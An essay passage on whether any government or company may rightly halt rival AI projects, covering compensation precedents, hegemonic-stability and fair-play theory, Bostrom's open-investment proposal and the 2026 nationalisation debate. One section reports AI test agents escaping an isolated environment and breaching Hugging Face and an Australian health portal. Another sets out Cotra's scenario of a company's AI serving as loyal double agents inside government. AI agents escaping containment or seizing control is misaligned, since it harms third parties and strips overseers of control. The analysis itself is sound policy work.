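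The European Union had planned to make suits against companies easier. Its 2024 due diligence directive required large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains, and gave victims a common right to compensation. The EU postponed the directive in 2025 and cut it back in February 2026. It now applies to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, according to the National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). A European AI company could therefore endanger many people and still have too few employees to be covered.

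The EU removed the common rules on liability, capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and gave companies until 26 July 2029 to comply, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the EU also dropped a rule that would have settled which country's law applies. A Kenyan who sued in Germany would therefore usually have to rely on Kenyan law, under the EU's general rule for injuries abroad.

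### What people received in the Marshall Islands and Bhopal

Even people with strong claims may receive little. UN Geneva (2024) reports that the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, which displaced communities and polluted land and sea. Islanders sued in American courts in the early 1980s, but their government then settled all their claims in return for a $150 million fund. The agreement barred American courts from hearing any further claims. The United States administered the islands for the United Nations from 1947 until 1986, so it was still in charge when voters approved the agreement in 1983.

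The Marshall Islands set up a tribunal to decide who should receive compensation from the fund. In 2000 and 2001 it awarded $385.9 million to the people of Enewetak Atoll and $563.3 million to the people of Bikini, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *John v. United States/People of Bikini v. United States*. Briscoe (2025) puts its total awards at more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage. The fund ran out of money in 2009. More than $23 million in injury awards and $2.2 billion in property awards remain unpaid, according to the country's nuclear commission, cited in BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. People therefore received roughly three quarters of what the tribunal awarded for injuries, but at most a few per cent of what it awarded for property. American courts dismissed new suits because of the settlement.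 The Marshall Islands also asked Congress for more money, and the UN Human Rights Council (2022) noted in October 2022 that this request was still pending.

The United States could have afforded to pay more. The broadcaster RNZ (2023) compares the islanders' fund with the compensation programme that Congress created in 1990 for people harmed by radiation in the United States. Congress began with $100 million and kept adding money, and payments eventually exceeded $2 billion. Yet the tests in the Marshall Islands had more than 90 times the explosive power of those in Nevada. The Americans had representatives in Congress who could ask for more, which probably explains much of the difference. The United States has given the islands other aid, and by its own count has paid them more than $1 billion in today's money.

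The defendant in the Bhopal case was an American company, Union Carbide, which owned 50.9% of the Indian firm that ran a pesticide plant in the Indian city. On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from the plant. India's government later recorded 5,295 deaths, while Amnesty International estimates that more than 20,000 people died over the following years. India made itself the victims' sole legal representative and sued in New York, but a judge there sent the case to India in 1986. India had sought $3.3 billion, but in February 1989 its Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, which Union Carbide paid within two weeks. About 570,000 people eventually received compensation, so the settlement averaged a little over $800 each before interest.

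Later claims failed. In 2010 India asked its Supreme Court for about 78 billion rupees more, arguing that the settlement had underestimated the deaths and injuries. The court refused in March 2023, partly because nobody had shown that the settlement was fraudulent, and criticised the government for never buying the insurance it had promised the victims. Residents who sued in New York over polluted groundwater also lost. India wanted to put Union Carbide's former chief executive, Warren Anderson, on trial, but the United States refused to extradite him, and he died in 2014.

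In both cases, the injured people's own government gave up their claims for a fixed sum before anyone knew how bad the harm would be. This happened even though India's government was elected and Marshallese voters had approved their agreement. So the shopkeeper has reason to worry about what Kenya might agree to on her behalf, whoever injures her. Union Carbide's quick payment shows that a company with enough money can be made to pay something, while a government's greater wealth was of little use to the islanders because they could not make it pay.

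### Whether it is better to be injured by a company

The shopkeeper could take a company to court far more easily than she could a government, but a company whose software had injured people in a hundred countries might go bankrupt before she won her case.

A company's home state might also protect it from lawsuits. In 2008 Congress gave immunity to telephone companies that had helped the American government conduct surveillance without warrants, which ended dozens of lawsuits. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men accused a Boeing subsidiary of arranging the CIA flights that took them to places where interrogators tortured them. An appeals court dismissed the case because a trial might reveal state secrets. A company that halted foreign AI projects at its government's request might therefore be almost as hard to sue as the government.

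An injured foreigner would probably do better against a company acting on its own than against a government, if the company can afford to pay for the injury. If millions of people were injured, only a government might have enough money, but it could decide for itself whether to pay foreigners. Chile eventually paid them after a change of regime, and Britain did after a lawsuit there.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, lists seven ways to hold the powerful to account, including legal action. Superiors can dismiss officials, supervising bodies can discipline an organisation, funders can withhold money, and courts can enforce the law. Customers and investors can leave, similar organisations can refuse to cooperate, and the public can damage a reputation. Grant and Keohane also ask whether power-holders should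 answer to the people who gave them power or to the people they affect. The shopkeeper is only in the second group, and other people control most of the seven methods.

Customers could leave a company that had injured a foreigner, at least while it still had competitors, and other governments could refuse to cooperate with a government that had done so. But Grant and Keohane think powerful states are particularly hard to constrain.

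### California's suit against OpenAI

Public officials can sometimes sue over a danger to many people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the company is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

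California Attorney General Bonta is suing on behalf of the people of California. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. In one such attack, in June, OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records, and that the Australian government learned of the breach almost three months later.

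An Australian patient could not bring Bonta's case. District attorneys and some other local officials may also sue over a public nuisance in the people's name, under Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 731*. A private person may sue only if the nuisance is "specially injurious to himself", according to Counsel Stack's *California Civil Code § 3493*. The shopkeeper's disability might meet that condition, but a patient whose records nobody opened would struggle to. Bonta has no duty to sue for either of them, and any civil penalties would go to public funds in California. Still, a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models more safely would also make people in Sydney and Nairobi safer.

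### Harm that no court can repair

Courts mostly deal with harm by awarding money afterwards, which works only if the victims survive and the defendant can pay. An AI disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue or compensate. Even if people survived, giving $10,000 to everyone alive would cost more than $80 trillion, well over half of what the world produces in a year.

A court would have to act in advance to prevent harm of this kind. The German judges were willing in principle to consider a flood that had not yet happened, but Lliuya's case took almost ten years, and a worldwide halt could be over in a week.

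## Whether providing a global benefit earns the right to decide

If courts are too slow to prevent a worldwide disaster, someone else has to, and perhaps only one actor has the means. A leading power might claim the right to act for the world because everyone needs something only it can supply. This claim does not depend on votes and extends to the shopkeeper in Nairobi, who needs protection from a dangerous AI as much as anyone in the acting country does.

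### Kindleberger's stabiliser

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the best-known version of this idea in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. According to *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008), Kindleberger expected a stabilising country to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad when times were bad, and supply emergency finance in a crisis.

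Stability of this kind is a public good, because nobody can easily be excluded from it and one country's use leaves as much for the others. Each country is therefore tempted to let others pay. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needed "one stabilizer", which would have to carry more than its share of the cost. In *Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy* (1981) he worried less about a country having too much power than about too many countries hoping for a free ride.

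He was explaining how stability comes about, not who has a right to rule, and other scholars soon described a more self-interested leader. Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner argued that dominant states open markets and set rules for their own benefit. Such a state might also threaten to cut off trade to make others pay. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) insisted on separating the benevolent version of the theory from the coercive one. A country strong enough to supply stability alone may also be strong enough to exploit everyone who depends on it. His models showed that a dominant power's decline can leave countries better off overall, with the gains distributed more fairly.

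The claim that only one country can maintain stability has not held up well either. Krasner's own version explained just three of the six periods of trade history he examined, and Robert Keohane pointed out that several states could maintain stability together. An actor that claims that it alone can do this for AI would need to show why several actors could not do it together.

### Asteroids and the temperature of the planet

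Some global goods need only one provider. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global goods by what it takes to supply them. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, because the disease could spread again from the last one. Slowing climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions. Other goods depend on the single best effort, and everyone benefits once one actor has done enough.

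Asteroid defence is a clear case for letting the provider of a global benefit decide. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. If a large asteroid were about to hit the Earth, few people would want NASA to wait for a world vote. But people in other countries could still have a complaint, because too weak a push might only move the point of impact from one country to another.

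Cooling the planet is much more controversial. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and Barrett noted in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* (2008) that one country might be able to afford this alone. But countries do not all want the same temperature, and spraying that one government intended as a benefit could change the rainfall that farmers depend on and cause a drought elsewhere.

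A halt to rival AI projects would be like asteroid defence if one of those projects was about to kill everyone. It would be more like cooling the planet if the danger was uncertain and the halt also delayed medicines and left one country far ahead of the rest.

### A provider that gains either way

Suppose an act costs the provider 10, brings it a benefit of 12, and also affects ten other countries. In one version, each of the others gains 5. In a second, each loses 3. In a third, each gains 5, but the provider's own benefit is only 8.

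| Provider's benefit | Effect on each of ten others | Provider's net result | Total for all eleven | Does the provider act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +5 | +2 | +52 | Yes |
| 12 | −3 | +2 | −28 | Yes |
| 8 | +5 | −2 | +48 | No |

A provider that considers only its own result acts in the first two versions, although acting in the second is disastrous for everyone else. In the third it does nothing, and the world loses 48. Kindleberger worried about this failure. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if some member would gain enough from a public good to pay for all of it. In the first version, the eleven countries are lucky to be such a group. But the provider is just as able and willing to act in the second version, so its ability and willingness don't show whether the act is good for outsiders.

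A duty to compensate losers would stop the provider only in the second version, where it would owe 30 after gaining only 2. Compensation is harder to arrange if five countries gain 5 and five lose 3. The total is then +12, but the provider cannot pay the losers 15 out of its own gain, so the winners would have to contribute. A provider could also miscalculate, and when several actors can act, the most optimistic is likely to go first.

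### Fair play and unrequested benefits

Even in the first version, where everyone gains, it takes a further argument to show that providing the benefit earns a right to decide. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered one in 1955, now known as the principle of fair play. It holds that when people limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. For example, someone who enjoys the safety of a country where others pay taxes and obey the law should do the same.

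This principle does not fit a lone provider very well. Simmons, in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes John Rawls's version, which applies to a just scheme whose advantages arise only if nearly everyone cooperates. One actor can supply a good that depends on a single best effort without that cooperation, so there is no joint enterprise for outsiders to join.

Restraint among AI developers fits Hart's principle better, because it works only if they all accept it. A developer in Seoul who is safer because her rivals have stopped may owe them the same restraint. But in the test case, the actor that imposes the halt can keep its own project running. If it does, it is the free rider under Hart's principle, because it benefits from everyone else's restraint without accepting any itself.

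Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that giving people benefits they did not request does not oblige them to give something in return. He imagined that 364 of your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing music and telling stories. Nozick thought you would not have to take a turn, even though you have enjoyed listening, because you never agreed to take part.

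The political theorist George Klosko replied that Nozick had chosen trivial goods. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (1987), he argues that people can owe a contribution to goods they never chose if the goods are worth the contribution, the scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly, and the goods are necessary for an acceptable life, as physical security is. We can presume that everyone wants such goods, whatever else they want.

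Protection from an AI that might kill everyone seems to be necessary in this sense, so Klosko's reply weakens Nozick's objection in the test case. The shopkeeper could not reasonably say that she has no use for it. To work out what she would owe, take the first version of the example, in which the benefits add up to 62 and the cost is 10. If the eleven countries shared the cost in proportion to their benefits, each of the ten would owe 5/62 of it, or about 0.8. That would be a reason to send some money to the provider, which is much less than a duty to obey the provider.

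Klosko discusses this gap in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (2025). Jiafeng Zhu argues that people who benefit from others' efforts may repay them in ways other than obeying their rules. For example, a runner who uses paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday might bake them cakes instead of helping. Klosko accepts this for small schemes but not for national defence. He argues that if everyone chose their own contribution, people would overrate what they did, and the country might lack soldiers because people chose to do things like make documentaries about the army instead.

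Someone has to decide what each person contributes in return for a benefit, and Klosko does not think it can simply be the providers. He imagines neighbours who trim the trees on Clara's street and then tell her to paint the firehouse red in return. This is unfair even if painting takes no more effort than trimming, because they had a say in the arrangement and she did not. For large schemes, he would settle such disputes by democratic procedures and follow the result. A foreign developer has no part in those procedures, so she is in Clara's position. Klosko's earlier essay, *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, also ties duties of this kind to compatriots, who produce security and other public goods together.

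In *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, Tosi (2017) goes further and tries to derive a right to command from fair play. Neighbours who share a well might adopt a rule that lets one of them, Jones, assign emergency repairs. Because they owe one another compliance with the rules, they have to do the repairs Jones assigns. Tosi applies this only to a state and its own subjects. For it to cover the developer in Seoul, she and the acting government would already have to share a scheme whose rules let that government assign tasks as Jones does. The government could not create such a scheme merely by supplying a benefit, though a treaty could create one.

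### Stopping atrocities without permission

People who want to rescue others from mass killing face a similar problem, and some philosophers think they may act without authorisation. In *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), James Pattison asks who may use force to stop atrocities on the scale of the Rwandan genocide. He denies that approval by the UN Security Council is essential. He gives the most weight to whether the intervener would be effective, counting the effects on the people it is trying to help, its own population and the rest of the world.

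He also asks whether the intervener would fight by strict rules, and whether it represents the opinions of its own citizens and of the people in the country where it intervenes. These qualities come in degrees. Any intervener that has enough of them overall may act, and the one that has the most overall has a duty to act.

This theory is more favorable to a leading power than fair play is, but it includes a check on outsiders' interests that Kindleberger's account lacks. A provider that gained 2 while ten other countries lost 3 each would fail that check. The theory doesn't rule out companies by definition, but a company would struggle to show that it represented anyone's opinions. An elected government could show this more easily for its own citizens, but not obviously for people in Seoul or Nairobi.

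The comparison has the same weakness as the lifeboat comparison, because nobody could see an AI disaster coming as clearly as reporters saw the killing in Rwanda. Pattison's reasoning could at most support stopping one dangerous project, not deciding what everyone may build afterwards.

### Benefits from companies and foundations

If providing a global benefit conferred standing, firms and charities would have it too. The drug company Merck has given away its treatment for river blindness since 1987, mostly in Africa, and the Gates Foundation has spent billions on vaccines. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its model Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). That helps Firefox users, but nobody would infer that Anthropic may tell them what to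 install, or that Merck may run Cameroon's health ministry.

Companies have also tried to provide disputed global benefits. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico that carried sulphur dioxide to reflect sunlight, hoping to sell credits for the cooling. Mexico's government then announced a ban on such experiments and complained that nobody had asked for its consent. It could have made the same complaint if a foreign government had released the balloons.

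Governments are more likely than companies to supply global public goods, including ones that help foreigners. A company gains only from benefits it can charge for, while a government has reason to count everything its citizens gain. If the 12 in the example is spread over millions of people who would never pay for it, a government may act where a company would not. Taxes also let a government fund the good without relying on voluntary payments. But these advantages give governments no more right than companies to command the people they help.

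Moreover, companies provide most of the benefit in AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares the roughly $3.3 billion that the American government invested in non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. If supplying the benefit earned the right to decide, these figures would favour the companies. Segal considers it an open question whether companies or the state should govern AI.

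### American leadership in AI as a benefit to others

Defenders of an American lead in AI often present it as good for the whole world. In *2028*, Anthropic says it wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China. It argues that a Chinese lead would help dictators everywhere automate surveillance and repression, and that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly. It says a comfortable lead would let democracies take more care and give them a stronger position in safety talks with Beijing. *2028* concludes that the responsibility should rest with "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes".

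Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since called for slower progress without giving up the lead in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, then an agreement among democracies to limit the pace of development, and finally coordination with authoritarian states where others can verify it. In *Part 2* (2026), he makes a provider's claim for his own company, writing that its founders expected a careful developer to reduce the overall risk from AI, including the risk from competitors' models.

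These arguments combine several benefits that reach foreigners in different ways. Preventing an AI disaster would be a public good, and the shopkeeper would share in it automatically. New medicines and AI tools are not public goods, because their owners can withhold them, as the June 2026 order on foreign access showed. The lead is different again, because one side can hold it only if the others do not. A Kenyan might well prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it would be odd to call American military superiority a benefit that the United States supplies to China.

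Whether the lead is a benefit also depends on the alternative. Anthropic compares it mainly with a world in which China catches up. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, compare a race to superintelligence with an agreement not to build it, and argue that the race is worse on its supporters' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people would hold more power than American democracy could probably survive. Katzke and Futerman think states would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify the others' compliance.

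The disagreement is partly about whether a large lead would make China more willing to negotiate or more frightened. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. This seems a fair objection if the lead is small. It is weaker if AI rapidly improves itself, as Amodei fears, but Bauschard points out that it is then unclear why the United States would still control its own AI.

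Other critics object to who is judging. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Klosko's point about bias applies here too, since people easily come to believe that arrangements that suit them are good for everyone. The American government is open to the same suspicion when it judges that American leadership benefits the world.

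Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that other countries have little say in how AI is built, tested or governed. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) gives figures from his essay. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity and China received 10%. The remaining 18% went to countries with almost four fifths of the world's people.

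Most of those countries lack computing power because it is expensive, so an American provider could truthfully say that they cannot protect themselves. China's case is different. Anthropic credits American export controls with holding back Chinese developers and wants stricter ones. The controls may be wise, but a country that works to keep a capability from others cannot claim the right to decide on the grounds that only it has that capability.

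## A government-run AGI project compared with a private one

Companies have built nearly all of the leading AI systems so far, while governments have been customers, regulators and occasionally opponents. A government could instead build the first AGI itself, either by nationalising a company or by starting its own project. If that project then halted its rivals, the halt would be an act of state from the start. Whether this would be better for foreigners than a halt by a private project depends on who would control each project and how easily one person could take it over.

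### Forethought's case for a government project

Forethought starts from the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. Whoever runs the project must decide whose instructions its AI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work), the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing a similar system. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid progress lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders.

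In that situation, a company's internal rules would in effect become a constitution for the world. Forethought objects that corporate governance was never designed or tested to control political power. An AI that obeyed the chief executive would make him close to a dictator. An AI that obeyed the board would be safer, but the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them, or ignore them once he had the AI. Even if the rules held, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Democracy, by contrast, is the best way of controlling political power that anyone has tried.

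The English East India Company ruled much of India for about a century, collected taxes there, and had a large army. Its record supports Forethought's distrust of companies, because it answered mainly to shareholders in London and kept collecting taxes in Bengal while a famine killed millions of people around 1770. But Indians got no vote in Parliament when the British government took over in 1858, and another famine in Bengal killed about three million people in 1943. For people outside the electorate, the change from a company to a partly elected government seems to have mattered less than Forethought's argument suggests.

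Forethought also expects the government to step in even if the project starts out private. A company's home government starts with far more force than the company, can monitor it, and can seize it once it looks too powerful. The private project would then become a government project that officials had set up in a hurry and without other countries. This prospect is a good reason to plan ahead, but it does not give the government a right to take over. It also weakens the worry about corporate rule, because a chief executive whom the government reliably stops would not rule anyone. The worry remains if the government might notice too late.

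Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly. It argues only that the world-government scenario makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that such a project is best all things considered. It also prefers a group of democracies to a single government. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly, with several projects staying close together, has little reason to accept the argument.

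### Bostrom's proposal to sell shares to the world

Nick Bostrom doubts that a government project would represent more people than a private one. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he points out that an American national project would give no ownership or influence to the roughly 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States. Even Americans might not control it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

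Bostrom suggests that one or more listed companies should develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including America's rivals. The host government would set safety rules but promise not to nationalise the companies or tax away their profits. Sovereign wealth funds and charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. He hopes that powerful people in many countries would then defend the arrangement because they had invested in it, and that rival states would have less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. He admits that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, but he thinks they would have even less under an American national project.

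He supports this with a calculation of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. One finds it by ranking people from least to most powerful and plotting the share of total control held by everyone up to each point. If *B* is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.

Suppose a fraction *p* of humanity shares all the control equally and everyone else has none. The curve stays at zero for most of its length and then rises in a straight line to 1 over the final stretch *p*. The area under it is a triangle with base *p* and height 1, so *B* = *p*/2 and

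Gini = 1 − 2(*p*/2) = 1 − *p*.

For the United States, *p* is 0.042, which gives a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from a published figure of 0.889 for wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. For example, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of public equities but only about 35% of wealth. On this measure, ownership of a company open to the world's investors is slightly less unequal than ownership of an American national project.

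The same formula gives about 0.83 for a Chinese national project and 0.82 for an Indian one, because China has 17% of the world's people and India has 18%. Both would be much less unequal than Bostrom's own proposal. But the formula assumes that every citizen has an equal say in the project, which Bostrom calls optimistic even for the United States. If a few dozen officials in Beijing made the decisions, *p* would be almost zero and the coefficient almost 1, regardless of China's population. The measure therefore favours any populous state unless its users first check whether citizens have any control over the project.

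Bostrom's ranking is reversed under another reasonable measure, the share of humanity needed to win a vote. If Americans controlled a project equally, just over half of them, or 2.1% of humanity, could win a vote. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger part of its shares, so about 1% of humanity might be enough to win a shareholder vote. A shopkeeper in Nairobi with no savings would have no control in either case, unless someone bought shares for her. Bostrom's calculation shows that foreign investors would do better under his plan, but most foreigners are not investors.

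His argument is stronger about money than about control. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits, and their own governments could tax some of that income. But he concedes that taxes on the company itself would go mainly to the country where it is incorporated.

### What Anthropic's shareholders control

Anthropic was still a private company when Bostrom wrote, but it has since become a good test of his proposal. In November 2026 it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). A foreign state also has a stake through Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC. *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the fund intends to remain an investor. Foreigners can therefore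 buy into a leading AI company, much as Bostrom hoped.

People who buy Anthropic's shares get very little control in return. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the share structure in Anthropic's October filing. The public can buy only Class A, one of five classes of share. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything and no right to profits. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic warns, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

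Another single share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trust has four members and one vacant seat. Its chair runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works in many poor countries. The others are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank who once advised Senator John McCain, and a physicist who advises the American government on national security. People abroad did not choose these trustees, however much the trustees may care about them. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

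The founders' share also changes Bostrom's calculation. If everyone else's votes were as unequal as world share ownership, with a coefficient of *G*, and seven people then received 50.1% of the total, the area under the curve would shrink to 49.9% of its former size. The new coefficient would be

1 − 0.499 × (1 − *G*),

or 0.95 to 0.96 for Bostrom's estimates. That is almost the same as his figure for an American national project. Even this flatters the company, because a group with 50.1% of the votes wins every time it agrees.

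Bostrom's proposal does not rule out giving founders extra votes. One of his examples includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, although he says that votes and profits should ideally both be spread widely. Founders have little commercial reason to follow that advice, because investors evidently accept unequal voting rights. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

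Shares could still be of some use to a foreign government. The founders could outvote a 1% stake in Anthropic, which cost roughly $14 billion at the offer price, a large part of Kenya's annual budget. Kenya could, however, afford $2 million of shares, or about 24,000, which is enough under Delaware law to sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. It would probably struggle to win, but it cannot buy a similar right to sue the American government.

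### Whether two approvals are safer than one

Bostrom's other main argument is that a regulated company faces more checks on its power than a state project does. The company needs approval from both its own leaders and the government before it can go ahead with a plan, which he calls "a kind of dual veto". A state project needs only the government's approval.

Suppose a government and a company would each approve a reckless halt one time in five and a justified halt nine times in ten. If they judge independently, requiring both approvals lowers the chance that a reckless halt goes ahead from 20% to 4%, and the chance that a justified one does from 90% to 81%. Requiring both is worthwhile only if a mistaken halt is a greater danger than failing to stop a disaster.

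The benefit also depends on the company and the government erring for different reasons. An American company and the American government both stand to gain when foreign projects stop, so they might both approve a halt that was bad for everyone else. Anthropic's record is mixed on this. It objected to the June 2026 order on foreign access, but its own limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

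A company's refusal constrains a government less when competitors can do the same work, as Anthropic found when the Department of War turned to other suppliers. The government needs only one of them to agree. A single leading company could refuse more effectively, but it would also be harder for anyone else to control.

One of Bostrom's suggestions would give foreigners a veto. Data centres could run only while they kept receiving coded messages from a group of countries. If the group had nine members and at least four had to send messages, six would have to withhold theirs to shut the data centres down. Bostrom intends this to protect foreign shareholders if the United States seizes the company. The same device could let Kenya and South Korea help stop a company or government from using its AI against other countries' laboratories, without buying shares. A state project could include it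 too. The American government seems unlikely to agree to it in either case.

### Who could seize power from inside

These approvals matter only while the people in charge still need them. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a leading AI company might stop needing them. The top companies are now a few months apart. If the best systems double in capability every year, a three-month lead makes a company about 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable.

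Cotra thinks governments will increasingly depend on AI to protect themselves from AI, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. If one company were far enough ahead, only its systems could provide that protection, and the police and army would have to rely on it. If that company had trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, it would in effect have filled the government with double agents. The company could also keep its best system to itself and develop weapons that threatened the American military.

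A president who controlled a state AGI project would be closer to seizing power than the head of a private one. He already commands an army, and the main obstacle to using it to stay in power is that soldiers, police and officials might refuse. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military work, which would make those people unnecessary. One reader replied to Cotra that a much more likely danger than a corporate takeover was partial or full nationalisation, in which the executive branch would decide what AI systems should value.

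A government project starts with stronger defences against a leader seizing power. Congress can investigate a project it knows about, courts can block it, and voters can replace the president. A company has a board, and at Anthropic the founders elect the members whom the trust does not. But in a state project, the person who might seize power already commands the army, whereas a chief executive would have to overcome the government and its army. So nationalisation seems to reduce the risk from chief executives by increasing the risk from presidents, and in an authoritarian state the ruler may already hold all the power.

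If someone seized power in the United States, American citizens would lose their votes. Foreigners, who have no vote there, would lose whatever protection they get from American courts, newspapers and voters who care about people abroad.

Cotra proposes two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would check that they complied. The first rule would help foreigners only if "anyone" included them, and the June order showed how quickly a government can exclude them. The second would help Americans more than foreigners. An AI that obeyed American law should refuse to help a president cancel an election, but it might agree to sabotage a laboratory in Seoul if American law allowed it.

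### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 would have given the American government part or all of the leading AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. Senior officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about stakes or profit sharing. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Masnick, 2026) quotes President Trump's hope for "almost a partnership with the American public" and mentions reports that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake. The journalist Spencer Ackerman went much further, describing AI in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he made clear that he wanted the government to seize the companies, not rescue them.

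Two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, made a more detailed case in a Singapore newspaper in May, which Khanna (2026) summarises in *Who should own AI?* before replying. The economists argued that states control nuclear technology because it can produce both electricity and bombs, and that AI may be dangerous enough to deserve similar treatment. They worried that a handful of companies would turn economic power into political power. They also thought the public had earned a share of the profits, because public money paid for much of the early research and the models learned from data produced by people everywhere.

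Khanna replies that uranium is a physical substance that a state can guard, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to universities and millions of laptops. He accepts that the safety argument has some force for the most capable models, but he expects state-owned laboratories to be slower and less inventive, and would rather the state act as a referee.

American critics raise similar objections. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that even partial government ownership would make officials choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He sees risks to competition and free speech, and thinks general taxes and regulations could handle AI's problems better. Masnick accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for attacking socialism while the government takes stakes in companies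 such as Intel and US Steel.

Khanna's and Thierer's objection partly depends on how dangerous AI is, because slower progress could be an advantage if the danger is a race. Their worry about political favouritism does not depend on that, and it also applies abroad. A government that owned half of an AI company would profit from restricting foreign competitors, so its claims about those competitors' safety would be harder to believe.

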